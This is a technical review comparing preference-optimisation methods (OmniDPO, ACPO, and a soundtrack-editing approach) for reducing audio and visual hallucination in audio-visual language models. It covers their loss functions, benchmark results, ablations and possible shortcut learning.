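Despite its name, the OmniDPO-10k dataset contains 9,141 pairs from 1,076 videos. In the AAAI conference version, Chen and colleagues (2026) add that two annotators checked each sample independently and that they removed the faulty ones.

In one published pair, the chosen response is "A band is singing for a music video", and the rejected one, that the band is posing silently for a photoshoot, is false. For the silent dog, the rejected answer might be "A dog stands in a yard", which is true but leaves out the rain. A pair like the second teaches the model to mention sounds but not to avoid inventing them.

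The loss adds a term for each channel. With $v$ for the video frames, $a$ for the sound, $q$ for the prompt, and $v^-$ and $a^-$ for the noisy versions, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OmniDPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda_V\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{vis}}+\lambda_A\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aud}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{vis}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w\mid v,a,q)-\rho(y_w\mid v^-,a,q)]\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aud}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w\mid v,a,q)-\rho(y_w\mid v,a^-,q)]\big)$$

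Each added term is mDPO's conditional term applied to one channel. Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.1, and trained all the model's parameters. They left out mDPO's anchored term.

Chen and colleagues argue that a model can satisfy the video term only by using the video. But a model could also satisfy it by detecting the noise. And if the noise is faint, a bark is still clear under it, so training risks the false rejection that Ding and colleagues found with altered videos. Chen and colleagues reply that the loss doesn't treat the answer as wrong, and only trains the model to be less sure when it has less information. That is reasonable only if the noise hides the bark.

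### OmniDPO's results

The table includes a run with the text pairs alone, which is ordinary DPO. CMM, the second benchmark, also uses yes-or-no questions, with a separate score for those about absent things. The last column covers absent sounds that one would expect from the picture, such as barking from the silent dog.

| Accuracy (%), Chen and colleagues | AVHBench: sounds | AVHBench: visible things | CMM: all present things | CMM: all absent things | CMM: absent sounds, misleading picture |
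|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 67.6 | 74.1 | 91.7 | 70.2 | 56.5 |
| with DPO | 68.7 | 71.7 | 92.8 | 73.3 | 66.0 |
| with OmniDPO | 77.5 | 84.4 | 93.3 | 74.7 | 63.5 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 72.8 | 74.7 | 88.1 | 63.9 | 56.5 |
| with DPO | 74.7 | 76.1 | 90.1 | 66.2 | 58.5 |
| with OmniDPO | 76.7 | 76.9 | 91.0 | 68.8 | 63.5 |

OmniDPO's largest gains are on AVHBench with Qwen2.5-Omni, where ordinary DPO barely improved answers about sounds and worsened answers about visible things. The correct answer to half of the AVHBench questions is "yes", so the error rates can be calculated from the published precision and recall. Before training, Qwen2.5-Omni answered "yes" to 64% of the questions about absent sounds. OmniDPO reduced this to 40%, while the share of real sounds the model confirmed fell only from 99% to 95%.

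The trade-off was worse for visible things. False "yes" answers fell from 40% to 10%, but the model missed 21% of the things that were in the picture, up from 11%. Some of the improvement therefore came from answering "no" more often. MiniCPM-o improved less, but on sounds it made fewer errors of both kinds.

On the CMM questions closest to the silent dog, ordinary DPO did better than OmniDPO with Qwen2.5-Omni. The scores on these questions are all multiples of 0.5, which is consistent with a set of 200 questions, so the difference is about five answers and could be chance. With MiniCPM-o, OmniDPO led by ten answers. Chen and colleagues write that DPO shows minimal gains or regressions on these questions, but their table shows a gain of 9.5 points for Qwen2.5-Omni.

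Their tables don't include a model trained with SFT on the chosen answers. For general ability, they report average gains of 2.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 3.6% for MiniCPM-o on the audio benchmark MMAU and the image benchmark MMMU. Neither benchmark combines sound and picture.

### ACPO: split captions and swapped soundtracks

Baid and colleagues object that a soundtrack with added noise still matches its video. If the video shows a dog, the model can still predict a noisy bark from the picture, so they replace the soundtrack instead of adding noise to it.

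Suppose a clip has the caption "A dog stands in a yard and barks". GPT-5 splits this into a visual caption, "A dog stands in a yard", and an audio caption, "A dog barks". A program then replaces the soundtrack with one from another clip, such as falling rain. The video still shows the dog, but the barking can no longer be heard, so the correct audio caption is now "Rain falls".

From this material ACPO makes two kinds of pair. Call the dog clip A and the rain clip B. An audio-attribution pair asks the model to describe what it hears in the swapped clip. The chosen response is the rain clip's audio caption, and the rejected one is the dog clip's visual caption:

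$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attr}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_B^{\mathrm{aud}}\mid v_A,a_B,q_{\mathrm{aud}})-\rho(y_A^{\mathrm{vis}}\mid v_A,a_B,q_{\mathrm{aud}})]\big)$$

An audio-sensitivity pair keeps the picture and the full caption and changes only the soundtrack:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sens}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_A^{\mathrm{av}}\mid v_A,a_A,q)-\rho(y_A^{\mathrm{av}}\mid v_A,a_B,q)]\big)$$

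The attribution pair is a response-side contrast, and the sensitivity pair is an input-side contrast. The sensitivity pair addresses the silent dog example more directly, because it makes "A dog stands in a yard and barks" less likely when the soundtrack contains only rain. The attribution pair rejects a description of the picture, not the sentence "A dog barks", so a model can lower the loss just by learning that an answer about sound should name sounds.

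Baid and colleagues started from 5,000 clips in VALOR, a set of videos whose captions describe both picture and sound. About 60% of the training pairs were their own, and the other 40% were text and noise pairs like OmniDPO's. They trained only the network that connects the audio encoder to the language model, for one pass over 5,000 pairs with $\beta=0.1$. Training took three hours on a single GPU.

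### ACPO against SFT, DPO and OmniDPO

All the runs below use VideoLLaMA2-7B. The DPO run uses clips with their original soundtracks and trains the model to prefer captions that cover both picture and sound over captions of the picture alone. The last two columns give CIDEr scores for descriptions of the sound in 400 ordinary clips and 400 clips with a swapped soundtrack. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference descriptions, and the team checked a tenth of them.

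| Baid and colleagues | AVHBench: sounds (%) | AVHBench: visible things (%) | CMM: absent sounds, misleading picture (%) | Sound captions, original | Sound captions, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.0 | 77.2 | 64.5 | 27.9 | 13.1 |
| SFT | 76.2 | 77.9 | 71.5 | 31.3 | 16.9 |
| DPO | 76.0 | 77.5 | 72.0 | 27.6 | 16.5 |
| OmniDPO | 78.4 | 78.7 | 77.5 | 33.0 | 18.9 |
| ACPO | 79.9 | 77.7 | 82.0 | 43.6 | 30.6 |

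Ordinary DPO does no better than SFT on the AVHBench sound questions and only half a point better on CMM's misleading pictures. The noise pairs seem to improve the results, and the swapped soundtracks add a little more. ACPO beats OmniDPO by 1.5 points on AVHBench and by about nine answers out of 200 on CMM. On AVHBench, ACPO reduced false "yes" answers about absent sounds from 41% before training to 23%, but it also raised the share of real sounds the model missed from 12% to 17%.

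The comparison may be unfair to OmniDPO, which Chen and colleagues designed for training the whole model. Baid and colleagues trained only the audio connection in every run, so a term that contrasts clean and noisy video would have had little in the model to change.

ACPO leads by much more on descriptions of sound. Part of that lead is probably style, since answering with sounds instead of sights is enough to raise the CIDEr score. When asked to describe the sound of a hillside scene, VideoLLaMA2 wrote that a man was leading cows up a hill, while the ACPO model wrote that a man was speaking and birds were chirping.

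Another example is better evidence that the ACPO model uses the audio. The video shows frogs, but the soundtrack has a woman speaking and a cat meowing. The ACPO model identified both sounds, while the other four reported a frog croaking.

The ablations suggest that neither kind of ACPO pair is essential. Accuracy on AVHBench's sound questions was 79.9% with both, 79.1% without the attribution pairs and 79.3% without the sensitivity pairs. Baid and colleagues also trained on one kind of pair at a time. Accuracy was 79.8% with only the sensitivity pairs, almost the same as with the full method, and 77.7% with only the attribution pairs.

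Baid and colleagues call swapped soundtracks essential to the attribution pairs, but training on these pairs with the original soundtracks still raised the score from the untrained model's 74.0% to 76.9%. Most of the gain therefore came without swapping. Swapping helped more with recognising sounds that were present, raising the share recognised from 75.7% to 81.1%.

Another control tested whether exposure to swapped clips is enough. SFT on captions of those clips left accuracy on sounds at 74.0%, so the rejected side of the pairs was useful. SFT also reduced accuracy on visible things from 77.2% to 64.3%.

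### When one channel gains, does the other lose?

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni with each added term alone. The CMM columns cover questions about absent things, for inputs that pair text with the picture, the sound or both.

| Accuracy (%), Qwen2.5-Omni | AVHBench: sounds | AVHBench: visible things | CMM: picture | CMM: sound | CMM: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.6 | 74.1 | 86.5 | 78.0 | 90.5 |
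| Audio term only | 76.7 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 93.5 |
| Video term only | 66.3 | 82.4 | 88.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 |
| Full OmniDPO | 77.5 | 84.4 | 89.5 | 83.5 | 94.5 |

Training on the video term alone lowered accuracy on absent things by 15 points when the input was sound and by 24.5 points when it was sound and picture together. After such training, a model that already relies on the picture would be more likely to report a bark from the silent dog. The audio term lowered accuracy on pictures by only 4 points, and it improved AVHBench accuracy on both visible things and sounds. It also accounts for about nine of the ten points that the full method gained on sounds.

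Using both terms avoided these losses on Qwen2.5-Omni. On MiniCPM-o, full OmniDPO still lost two points on CMM questions that ask about absent things when the sound is misleading.

ACPO carries a similar risk even though it trains only the audio connection. When a video has sound, the language model processes both channels together, so a change in the audio vectors can alter its description of the picture. Baid and colleagues argue that the design guarantees the model's handling of pictures is unaffected, but this is true only for input without sound. Training on the sensitivity pairs alone lowered accuracy on visible things below that of the model before ACPO training.

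The design of those pairs may explain the fall. When rain replaces the barking, "A dog stands in a yard" is still true, but the loss lowers the probability of the whole caption, which is a partial false rejection. Comparing only "A dog barks", which the split captions already supply, would avoid this.

Full ACPO kept accuracy on visible things at 77.7%, and CIDEr for captions of picture and sound together barely changed, from 18.3 to 18.4. On CMM, accuracy fell slightly, from 89.8% to 88.3% for questions that combine picture, sound and text, and from 85.0% to 83.5% for questions in which sound might mislead the model about the picture. Baid and colleagues point out that a model that ignores sound can't be misled by it, so a model that uses sound will lose some accuracy on the second kind of question.

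The ACPO model can also leave out visual detail. For a video of someone opening a package, VideoLLaMA2 described the small sandwich inside, but the ACPO model described a woman speaking and crumpling plastic and left out the sandwich.

### Mismatch or listening?

A model could satisfy ACPO's sensitivity pairs without identifying any sound. It only has to detect that the soundtrack doesn't match the picture and make the caption less likely when that happens. For example, it could detect a mismatch when footage of a barking dog is paired with the sound of rain. The same model could still report barking in an unaltered video of a quiet dog, because there is no mismatch to detect.

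Baid and colleagues varied how well the replacement track matched the picture, using a model that scores the similarity of sounds and images. Close matches should make the shortcut harder to use. With the sensitivity pairs, close matches gave 79.8% accuracy on sounds and poor matches gave 79.4%, so the shortcut doesn't seem to be the main source of the gain. The evidence is weak, though, because "close" only means closer than the other replacements, and a close track could still be an obvious mismatch.

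The descriptions of swapped clips are stronger evidence, because a model can notice a mismatch without recognising that the sound is a cat. That test also used plausible replacements ranked by a language model. By contrast, *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) describes 250 swapped clips chosen for the lowest similarity between picture and sound. The low similarity makes it easy to tell whether an answer came from the picture, but also makes the swap easy to detect.

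A stricter preference pair would use the dog video with the rain soundtrack, with "Rain falls" as the chosen answer and "A dog barks" as the rejected one. Both answers describe sounds, so the model can't tell them apart by style. Both are also paired with the same swapped clip, so detecting the swap doesn't help. The model has to identify the sound, and the rejected answer is the one the picture suggests.

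Even that pair can't help with sounds the encoder misses. In one of ACPO's published failures, coins clink briefly while a man speaks, and every model tested, including ACPO, answered that the coins made no noise.

*When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026) uses a wider range of edits to test and train models. Its test, THUD, swaps soundtracks, mutes them, or shifts them in time. Muting tests whether the model detects that there is no sound. Shifting is the hardest edit to detect from content alone, because a bark that comes two seconds late still suits a dog. The model has to compare when the dog's mouth opens with when the bark occurs.

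Training on 10,000 preference samples, a mix of such edits and general preferences about events in videos, raised accuracy on the edited clips by 28 percentage points. The team reports no loss on general video and audiovisual question answering. The training pairs and the test use the same kinds of edit, so part of the gain may come from learning to spot these edits.
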